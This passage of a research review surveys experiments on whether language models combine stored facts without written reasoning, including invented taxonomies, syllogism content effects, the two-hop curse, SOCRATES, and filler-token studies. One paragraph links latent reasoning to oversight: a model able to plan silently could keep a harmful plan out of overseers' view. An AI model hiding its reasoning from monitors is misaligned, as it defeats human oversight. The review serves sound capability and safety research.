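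The models gave the highest probability to properties they had seen with a creature, a lower probability to the sibling's property, and the lowest to the properties of distant creatures. When the researchers removed the shared properties from training, the sibling's property was no longer more probable than those of distant creatures. The names and sentence patterns alone did not produce the grouping, so it must have come from the shared properties.

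They also recovered the tree from the models' internal states. A clustering procedure paired the creatures whose states were most alike, then repeatedly paired the most similar groups. It reproduced the tree exactly in the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and came close in a smaller Pythia model. It did neither in the same models before they had learned about the creatures. The procedure always produces a balanced tree, so the shape is not evidence, but only one of the 315 ways to arrange eight creatures in such a tree is correct.

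Inferring that the ruper shares the bisder's property is induction, not deduction. Learning that robins have certain bones makes it more likely that sparrows have them too, but doesn't guarantee it. Sobotka and colleagues call the inference "correct" when it follows the tree. It is a sensible guess, but nothing in the training text implies that rupers chubble bragely.

The experiment still matters for deduction because it shows that a model can group creatures in ways that no sentence describes and use the groups to answer new questions. A model could conclude that "gruds are rony" in the same way, without using the sentence that classes gruds as abmes. One could check this by adding a property that belongs to gruds alone, such as "gruds are flisk" (barking), and then asking about plims. The training text implies that plims are rony but not that they are flisk, whereas resemblance alone would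 make the model more likely to accept both.

The induction advantage generally shrank as models got larger when the invented text stayed the same, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can memorize each fact separately and so has less need to group creatures. The larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster and generalized from them more slowly, which supports this explanation. Training beforehand on a larger amount of ordinary text, by contrast, strengthened the grouping.

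The result on size is limited because the experiment held the training data fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training, so the models differed in learning rate as well as size. A weaker tendency to generalize between siblings might even be an advantage if it meant fewer false guesses. The experiment did not test how size affects a model's ability to infer properties from a stated category.

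The groups also depended on continued training on the invented sentences. When that stopped, both the memorized facts and the advantage faded within a few hundred training steps. The tree was small and perfectly regular, and until then its sentences had appeared in every batch of training text, far more consistently than a rare fact normally would.

### Believable conclusions

People often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, as Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar bias in language models in 2024, both in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle about testing a rule. To measure it, one has to vary the logic and the truth of the conclusion independently. Two examples from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, set them against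 each other:

- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. (Valid, with a false conclusion.)
- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. (Invalid, with a true conclusion.)

They made 1,280 such arguments and asked models whether each was valid. The prompt contained all the information needed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for two of Alibaba's models, with and without written steps.

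| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average accuracy lost when belief and logic conflict. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B lost 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones, an average of 34.8. Writing out its reasoning reduced the effect to 9.6 points. For Qwen3-14B, the same change reduced it from 21.3 points to 1.4.

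Some of this may reflect a disagreement about logic. The argument about canines is valid only if canines exist. Traditional logic assumes that they do, while in modern logic "all canines are cats" can be true even if none exist. A model using the modern rule might reject this argument but accept one of the same form about labradors because it has learned that labradors exist, which would look like a bias towards true conclusions.

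Models differ on this rule. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested them on 24 forms of syllogism, all valid in traditional logic but only 15 of them valid in modern logic. OpenAI's o3 agreed with modern logic more than 99% of the time, so it agreed with traditional logic only about 62% of the time, close to 15 out of 24. GPT-4o instead agreed with traditional logic in at least 93% of cases. A model that consistently follows one rule will therefore lose marks if the answer key uses the other.

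Models' internal states also suggest that they confuse believability with validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal state when it judged arguments valid and its average when it judged them invalid, which gives a direction in the space of internal states. They found a direction for judging statements true or false in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This was far higher than for two unrelated judgments they used as controls. Adding the "true" direction to the model's internal state could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models with more closely aligned directions also showed larger content effects.

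Most models tested in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also did better when the logically correct answer matched prior belief. Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote plausible-looking steps to the answer that belief favoured. One model accepted an invalid argument because its reasoning treated an obvious fact about real animals as if it followed from the premises.

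Models trained to reason at length can err in the other direction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on arguments that people accept in everyday life although they are not strictly valid. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed with the everyday judgment on 25% of them, and the larger gpt-oss-120b on 12%. Models without such training leaned towards the everyday reading by default. So if a model won't conclude that a bird can fly because some birds can't, the cause may be a strict reading of the question rather than a missing fact.

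Prior belief seems to interfere less with reasoning about inheritance than with reasoning about rules that have exceptions. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when new information conflicts with their expectations. On its scale of bias, GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 for rules with exceptions and 0.25 for inheritance, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.67 and almost zero. However, the inheritance problems were simpler, which may explain part of the difference.

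For stored facts, invented words such as "gruds" remain the best control, because a model has no prior beliefs about them.

### The same logic with the premises in the prompt

Putting the premises in the prompt, as in the benchmark with the gruds, shows whether a model can do the logic at all. The strongest models now make very few mistakes on classical syllogisms in this setting. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms and asked it to draw a diagram of each argument where possible. GPT-5 judged 255 correctly when the terms were ordinary words and all 256 when they were long random symbols. But a correct judgment doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, since GPT-5 gave a wrong explanation for 16 of the 255 and for about a tenth of those with random symbols.

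Choosing the right premises from a larger collection is harder and more like looking up stored facts. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), includes this as well as judging validity. Its combined score is

accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

so a system loses credit if it is accurate mainly when belief and logic agree.

In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a smaller Google model to select, from about 40 statements about invented things, exactly those needed to prove a conclusion. Fine-tuning taught the models the task, while the facts for each problem were given in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini was almost perfect on chains of "all" statements, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", and still scored 98% on the longest ones.

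Other forms were harder. One required the model to combine two chains of "all" statements with a "some are not" statement:

- All A are B.
- All C are D.
- Some A are not D.
- So some B are not C.

GPT-4o-mini selected the right premises for arguments of this form 84% of the time, but 54% when the chains were longest. When its training left out the shortest examples, it scored only 20% on short arguments of this form, and its accuracy on short arguments of all forms fell from 98% to 76%. The scoring required the smallest possible set of premises, so some answers were marked wrong only because they included unnecessary ones. Accepting those answers would have raised the 76% by about nine points.

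Training can improve this skill in much smaller models. Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *A MIND for Reasoning*, trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on many sets of premises, each with three worked examples of the same form. The trained models chose premises better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini.

The grud inference is a chain of two "all" statements, the form that models handle best when the premises are in the prompt. A comparison with premises learned in training has to use the same model and the same facts, because GPT-5's near-perfect score doesn't show what an older or smaller model can do. The prompt should also include irrelevant statements, because the model's weights contain many facts besides the two it needs.

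### Moving an animal to another category

Changing the category of a familiar animal tests deduction against word association, resemblance and prior belief all at once. For example, if a labrador were a kind of cat, it should meow. A model that infers properties from the category will answer "meow", while one that relies on what it learned about labradors in training will still answer "bark".

In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 such changes, involving 164 animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles. They made each change to Meta's language model Llama 2 7B in three ways: fine-tuning, ROME (which alters selected weights), and a prompt beginning "Imagine that a labrador was a kind of cat". None of the three methods mentioned any properties. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the new category and its properties. Nineteen people answered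 similar questions after being told to imagine the change.

| Percentage correct | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

The properties that should change are the best test of deduction, because even the unedited model gets most of the others right. A labrador, for example, has four legs whether it is a dog or a cat. Fine-tuning almost always taught the model the new category, but the model then got only 23% of the changed properties right, which is about chance. ROME and the prompt did better than chance but still fell far short of people. Changing the category worked slightly better for less familiar examples, such as the Pekingese, perhaps because the model had weaker prior associations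 to override.

One explanation is that the model stores "labradors bark" separately from "labradors are dogs". In Quillian's tree, moving the labrador under *cat* would change everything it inherits at once. But if the model has also learned the properties directly, or they are part of its representation of a labrador, changing the link to *dog* leaves them in place. Alternatively, fine-tuning and ROME may have changed only how the model completes "a labrador is a type of", and not whether it treats labradors as dogs.

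That can't explain the result for the prompt, which stated the new category at the start of every question. The model still gave the right answer for fewer than half of the changed properties. The prompt gave only one premise, so the model had to get the properties of cats from its weights while ignoring what its weights stored about labradors. But Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, so these scores shouldn't be taken as typical of current models.

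Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one category tree of the invented creatures and then on another that grouped them differently. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but they learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first. Conflicting information in the prompt was more effective than retraining. After enough repetitions of a list of properties that implied a different grouping, the models followed the prompt instead of the tree they had learned.

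In these experiments, the models learned the new groups from many statements about the creatures' properties. TAXI is a more direct test of deduction because models were told only the new category and had to infer the properties.

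## Teaching two facts separately and asking for the conclusion

A model told that a labrador is a kind of cat learns one new premise and must combine it with what it already knew about cats. A stricter test uses two invented premises, taught in separate documents, so that the model can't have read the conclusion anywhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test in *The Two-Hop Curse*, with two-hop questions about invented married couples, and found that the models failed completely. In 2025 they revised the paper and changed its title because they had found that models can combine two separately learned facts when one of them is real.

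### The test with invented couples

The researchers made up 693 triplets of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token. Hay is the bridge between the two facts, so a model asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse should answer "Showing".

Each triplet gives four pairs of question and answer:

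- whom Russ is married to;
- where Hay was born;
- where Russ's spouse was born, with an answer that names Hay on the way to the city;
- where Russ's spouse was born, with the city alone as the answer.

For 450 triplets, all four pairs went into the training data. These examples were meant to encourage the model to learn a general way of combining facts, which would save it from memorizing 450 separate answers. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single-fact questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every pair in 30 ways, so that the model would learn the fact rather than one particular sentence. The total number of training pairs is therefore

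450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 54,000 + 14,580 = 68,580.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these pairs. When a model had to answer directly, they marked a response wrong if it also named the spouse, because this writes out the intermediate step.

### Why the loss on shuffled answers is the right baseline

Accuracy can miss a weak ability. If a model favours the right city slightly but favours another city more, it gets the question wrong. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the right answer:

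loss = −log P(right answer | question).

However, the loss also falls for reasons unrelated to deduction. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of nearly 12. Once it had learned that the answer is always one of, say, 243 invented cities, its loss would fall to ln 243, or about 5.5, even if it gave every city the same probability.

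To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the answers among the test questions and computed the loss again as a baseline. Anything the model has learned about the form of the answers, or about which cities are common, lowers both losses equally. Only information connecting a question to its city can make the loss on the right answers lower than the baseline. Suppose the model gave the correct city, "Showing", three times the probability of an average city, but gave another city an even higher probability. Its accuracy on that question would be zero, but its loss would be about ln 3, or 1.1, below the baseline.

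### What the models could and couldn't do

All four models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but they had seen these in training. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, though GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers think OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be the cause.

When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance. Llama 3 8B got none of the 243 test triplets right, so its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 1.2%. The researchers could measure the loss only for Llama and Qwen. In both, it stayed close to the loss on shuffled answers throughout training, so these two models showed no sign of a weak ability that their wrong answers might have hidden.

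Direct answers were at chance with or without the 450 demonstrations, but Llama did much worse at written step-by-step reasoning when its training data contained no examples of it.

These couples are as isolated in the training data as the fictional celebrities in the reversal experiments. The data contains only two facts about Hay, and no other fact would help a model infer where Russ's spouse was born.

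### Two attempted repairs

The models may have failed because they stored the two facts in the wrong order across their layers. To test this, the researchers trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the models still couldn't combine them.

The second repair assumed that the model never worked out who the spouse was. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded a middle layer for representing the bridge:

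total loss = ordinary loss + *c* × bridge loss,

where *c* sets how much the new term counts. They tried two versions. The "logit lens" version treats the middle layer's state as if it were the last layer's and rewards it for predicting the word "Hay". The "embed lens" version rewards the state for resembling the list of numbers that encodes "Hay" when the word enters the model. Neither version improved direct answers.

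This second failure doesn't show what a model would do with a correct bridge on a new question. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions, so the models had learned to represent the spouse only for the couples whose two-hop questions they had trained on. The added loss term also didn't reward using the bridge for a second lookup.

### Putting the facts together

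Llama 3 8B did better when each training document contained both facts about a couple, the marriage first and then the birthplace. It then answered some of the unseen two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. Lampinen and colleagues also put both premises side by side when they trained a model on syllogisms with "all" and "some", and the fine-tuned model also beat chance.

This may not be deduction. The researchers themselves suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, training can link them directly, without going through Hay. They also tried putting other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing had little effect on the score, but facts about other couples lowered it. With three other couples in between, accuracy was about 5%, which is above chance. But such a document names only four cities, so a model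 that learned only which cities appeared with Russ would be right about a quarter of the time. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than the shuffled baseline.

Llama 3 8B could also answer some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. But the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* barely beat guessing on a similar test, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

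### One invented fact and one real one

For the revised paper, the researchers kept the first fact invented but made the second one real. They taught Llama 3 8B only that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked when her favourite language was released or who created it. No text connects her with Scala's creator, so a model that does better than chance must be combining the two facts.

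They made 17 sets of about 20 such people, linked to languages, countries and other real things. On average, the fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the new facts and about 65% of those about the real ones. They correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps, and their loss was well below the shuffled baseline.

The models answered 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, but they didn't know both facts for every question. They lacked the second fact for about 35% of the questions and the first for less than 1%, so they knew both for at least 64%. Even if all the correct answers were to those questions, the models combined the facts in at most 20 ÷ 64, or about 31%, of the cases where they knew both. The compositionality gap is therefore at least 69%. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since years and countries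 are easier to guess than invented cities. The 20% is also an average, and accuracy varied widely between subjects.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test with 18 sets and 1,380 two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B scored 17%, close to the original result, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 11%. When the question named the real item instead of the invented person, and so needed only the second fact, they scored 67% and 66%. Shi also retested both versions of the bridge loss. The better one raised the two-hop scores to 22% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, still far below their scores on the second facts alone.

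### From a "curse" to a warning about tests

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues conjectured that language models in general might be unable to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, a fundamental limitation like the reversal curse. The result with Scala ruled that out, because a model with such a limitation would have scored at chance there too. Shi still uses the name "two-hop curse", but for a partial failure.

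The revised paper warns of two opposite mistakes. A test with real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine them, because the model may have memorized the answer or read both facts in one document. For example, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reliably add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without written steps, but that question had been public since 2023. Testing only with invented facts can understate the ability, because brief fine-tuning on artificial questions is very different from how a model normally learns.

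The authors care about this because a model that can't reason silently would have to write its plans down, where overseers could spot a harmful one. In the revision, they are more cautious about drawing that conclusion from trivia questions, since the facts an AI system needs for a harmful plan may already be in its prompt. They suggest testing directly whether such systems can complete harmful tasks without written reasoning.

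### The bridge as output and as input

The researchers hypothesize that the model fails with invented couples because its internal representations of a person as an output and as an input may not match. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns what to do when it receives "Hay" as an input. The two-hop question requires the result of the first lookup to start the second, but training on the separate facts never required the two representations to match.

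This would explain why writing out the steps helps, because a written "Hay" is an ordinary input. It also fits the model's success when the facts share a document, where it can go from Russ to Showing without using Hay.

The hypothesis does not explain the result with Scala. Fine-tuning taught the model to output "Scala" in the same way as "Hay", yet the model could sometimes use Scala for a second lookup. The authors say they can't account for this. Perhaps a model that has read about Scala in thousands of documents, sometimes as the subject of a sentence and sometimes as the answer to a question, already represents it in much the same way in both roles.

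Work on synthetic data gives this idea some support. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a "zero-hop" task to the training data, in which the model maps an item to itself. With this task added, models reliably answered two-hop questions, although the paper describes a one-layer model's solution as a kind of shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning. Shi (2026) tested the output-and-input explanation more directly by changing how a language model represents the bridge.

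*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compared how much information transformers of different sizes could store and concluded that they have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions, unless they write out the steps. If so, a model that had learned Hay's birthplace only as the answer to a direct question would lack the second copy.

Real facts also differ in how usable they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact "active" if the model can draw further inferences from it and "inert" if the model can only recall it. Facts that a simple linear formula could easily read from the model's internal states before fine-tuning were more likely to support further inferences. This measure predicted those inferences better than recall did. The inferences were probably generalizations rather than deductions, but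 a similar difference between facts could help explain why Llama combined some pairs and not others.

### Which conclusions a new fact supports

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) had already paired invented facts with real ones, using the invented fact as either the first or second step of the inference. When it comes first, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and should infer that people in his city speak Japanese. When it comes second, the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and should name him as the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

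Each version had 20 people and 20 cities. The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 for the most probable, so guessing would give the correct answer an average rank of 9.5. This measure is more lenient than asking the model to write the answer, because the right language only has to be more probable than the others on the list.

They fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and in some runs froze part of the network so that it had to store the new facts elsewhere. The table gives the average rank of the right conclusion.

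| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts perfectly, so a perfect score on direct questions doesn't show which conclusions it can draw. If only the last eight layers store John Doe's city, the model retrieves Tokyo too late to look up the language. If only the first 24 layers store Tokyo's mayor, the model passes through them before it has identified which city has the temple.

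Layer order matters here, although arranging the layers did not help with the invented couples. The two results are compatible if storing facts in the right layers is necessary but not sufficient. OLMo also had what Feng and colleagues call extractive structures, which are parts formed during its original training that could use the new fact. Earlier parts of the network detect John Doe and provide the cue, the newly changed weights produce Tokyo, and later parts turn Tokyo into Japanese.

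Feng and colleagues suggest that a model builds these structures when it reads a conclusion after learning the underlying fact, because it can then predict the conclusion better by learning to use the stored fact. A model that reads the conclusion first can only memorize it.

To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on facts and conclusions about 80 people, with the facts first, the conclusions first, or the two mixed together. They then taught it only the "dax" facts about 20 new people. The model was much better at inferring the new people's animals after the facts-first or mixed training than after the conclusions-first training, though it had learned the statements about the first group in every case. Even with the conclusions first, it improved slightly on the new people,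 which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

In another experiment, they took the weight changes from the stage when OLMo learned the conclusions and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The copy could then infer the animals that followed from its own facts, and their average rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the added changes came from a model that had learned the conclusions without the facts, the rank was 8.38. So the first changes must have contained a way of getting from cities to animals, not just a list of people and their animals. They also contained some memorized answers, because the animals from the original training moved up the ranking too.

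This may help explain why 450 demonstrations taught the models nothing they could apply to new couples. The 20 new people in the animal experiment were linked to the same cities as the first 80, so OLMo had already practised the second step, such as going from Tokyo to the tiger. In the spouse test, each couple had a different spouse as the bridge, and the models had never practised recalling that spouse's birthplace as a second step.

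Whether these inferences succeed also depends on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo learned the new facts about as well as at 0.000003, but it was much worse at drawing conclusions from them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed weaker versions of the same effects and needed different learning rates. A researcher who tried only one setting could easily have concluded that a model could not make the inference. In preliminary experiments for the revised paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain why their models failed with two invented facts but sometimes succeeded with one.

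## Testing chains of real-world facts, from two steps to six

Fine-tuning lets researchers choose the facts a model learns, but those facts may behave differently from ordinary knowledge. Researchers can instead test real facts from pretraining, the model's original training on a huge body of text. However, they don't control what that text contains, so it may have included the conclusion as well as the premises.

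*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can deduce the answer from two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. But it could also say "the United States" because Johansson is American, or because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Most of the work in building a test from real facts is removing questions like this one.

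### Filtering out answers that need no deduction

Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and events. They joined pairs of facts that share an item, called the bridge, and wrote each pair as a sentence for the model to complete. For example, the model might have to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year Ryan Cayabyab was born. The bridge is 1954 and the answer is Linus Pauling.

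As with the compositionality gap, a question counts only if the model knows both facts, here when Cayabyab was born and who won the chemistry prize in 1954. The model's latent composability is the share of these questions it gets right, which equals one minus the gap.

To exclude conclusions the models might have memorized, the researchers removed every question whose first and last items appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. They searched for every name Wikidata lists for each item. Commercial models train on other text too, so for one group of questions they also searched Google's index of roughly 400 billion documents. Removing the extra matches lowered the models' scores by only about 3% in relative terms, although few questions were left.

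A drawback of this filter is that the remaining questions tend to pair items that few people would think of together, such as a Filipino composer and an American chemist, because famous people and places appear in documents with almost everything. The filter reduced about 100,000 candidate questions to 32,000. The researchers then removed many questions of the most common kind, which left 7,232.

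A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Qwen 2 72B, one of Alibaba's models, correctly answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921). It gave the same answer to "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", which mentions neither Balke nor 1921. Yang and colleagues discard a correct answer if the model also gives it when such details are missing. They don't discard wrong answers in the same way, so the filter probably lowers scores a little. If a model gets 20 out of 100 questions right and could have guessed 5 of them, its score becomes 15 out of 95, or 16%, even if it deduced some of those five.

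Some names reveal the intermediate answer. It is easy to guess from its name that the University of Washington is in the United States, so a question about the national anthem of the university's country requires recalling only one fact. The researchers asked two older models to guess the country from the name alone and dropped the question if either succeeded.

Writers introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. The question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" may then require only one fact instead of two. For this reason, Ryan Greenblatt excludes such questions from the newer dataset he describes in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

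Finally, a model may write the bridge before the answer, as in "1984, United States", or list several candidates. Yang and colleagues excluded both kinds of response. They also told the models to fill in a blank without explaining, because models trained to follow instructions otherwise tend to write out their reasoning.

### From GPT-3 to SOCRATES

Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They tried to write questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in training text, but they did not check that text. Yang and colleagues later searched one public collection of text and found the first and last items together for 85% of the 8,693 celebrity questions. The share was 100% for questions asking for the capital of a celebrity's country. Questions asking for the country's name in Urdu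 had the fewest matches and made up 372 of the 1,278 questions with no match.

A shared document makes a right answer weak evidence of deduction, though it doesn't prove that the model used the document. If the GPT-3 models took some of these shortcuts, they were worse at combining facts than their scores suggested.

In October 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models. In Llama 3, it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. These figures average four tasks with 100 questions each. Only two of the tasks use encyclopedic facts, while the others involve arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. The researchers did not filter out items that appear together in text, so the gap for real deduction could be larger.

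They also compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and 49% for GPT-4o, an ordinary one. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so the smaller gap is an effect of written steps.

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES and got much more uneven results. The two best models did very well or very badly depending on the bridge entity.

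| Bridge | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are a poor measure of the models' general ability, because the bridge is a year in 96% of the questions. If the test had equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Questions about countries were more likely to fail the document filter, because the people and universities in them often appear in the same text as facts about their countries.

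The high score for countries is based on far fewer questions, but chance can't explain a difference of nearly 80 points. Even if GPT-4o knew both facts for only 50 of the 166 questions, the standard error would be about five points.

When the models could write out the steps, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1% when told to think step by step "only internally", even with a hint about which intermediate fact to find. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4.

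To measure the filters' effect, the researchers built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of questions but no protection against shortcuts. Average scores on it were about three times as high, so a researcher using it would have credited the models with a lot of deduction they may not have done.

The cleanest evidence that a model can combine ordinary facts comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers released all its training text in order, along with 557 saved versions from different stages of training, so Yang and colleagues could check the full training text instead of relying on similar documents. They found 110 questions for which OLMo learned both facts but the first and last items never appeared together in its training text. At some stage OLMo answered 13 of them correctly, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after learning both facts. That rate is low,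 but the order is what one would expect from deduction.

### Two and three hops in newer models

Greenblatt published results for newer models around the start of 2026. The questions in this dataset chain together unrelated facts, usually through a number. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

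Nobody writes about Tesla and radon together for this reason, and the dataset relies on such unusual combinations to prevent shortcuts, without a search of training text. Greenblatt also chose question patterns with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When it gets a full question wrong without written reasoning, a missing fact is therefore rarely the cause. The older models may not have known all the facts, and the scores below include every question.

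| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts with padding. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models did not always do better. Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5, which is cheaper to use and may be smaller.

Greenblatt also tested whether models struggle to recall several facts at once or to use one fact to find the next. One set of questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as a person's age at death and the atomic number of an element. The model can look up both facts directly from the question. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. Another set asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that depends on the result. Their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

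That last step is easy by itself, since a model given the number 86 can answer "radon". So the failure involves looking up a fact from a number the model has just computed but not written down.

### Why counting to 300 helps

Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score. It also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Researchers often call such padding "filler tokens". Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

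In July 2026, Brauer, Verdun and Marks showed in *Reading Between the Dots* that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, also benefit from filler. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the model has to find the city first. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. A large Qwen 3 model gained less, from 43% to 47%.

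Filler made of dots, ordered numbers or ordered letters worked about equally well. On a simpler task, in which the model added a given number to a remembered fact, scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse than ordered ones. Filler placed before the question had no effect. When filler became very long, it stopped helping and then lowered accuracy.

The position of the filler matters because a model processes text from left to right, so only the internal states at positions after the question can depend on it. Brauer and colleagues swapped the states at the dots between two questions that shared an addend but asked about different facts. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, which confirmed that its answers depend on information in those states.

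Padding lets a standard transformer do more work in parallel, which may give it more chances to find the first fact early enough to use it. But padding adds no layers, and 300 extra positions don't lengthen the longest possible series of steps, because layer 20 at each position can use only what the lower layers have computed there and at earlier positions.

Repeating the question may also help because the model can use the entire first copy while processing the second. In a single copy of "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model processes the words about the element before it reaches Tesla's name. Repetition can also partly replace solved examples. On sums of two facts, five repetitions without solved examples raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7% to 84.7%, almost the score it reached with both repetition and examples.

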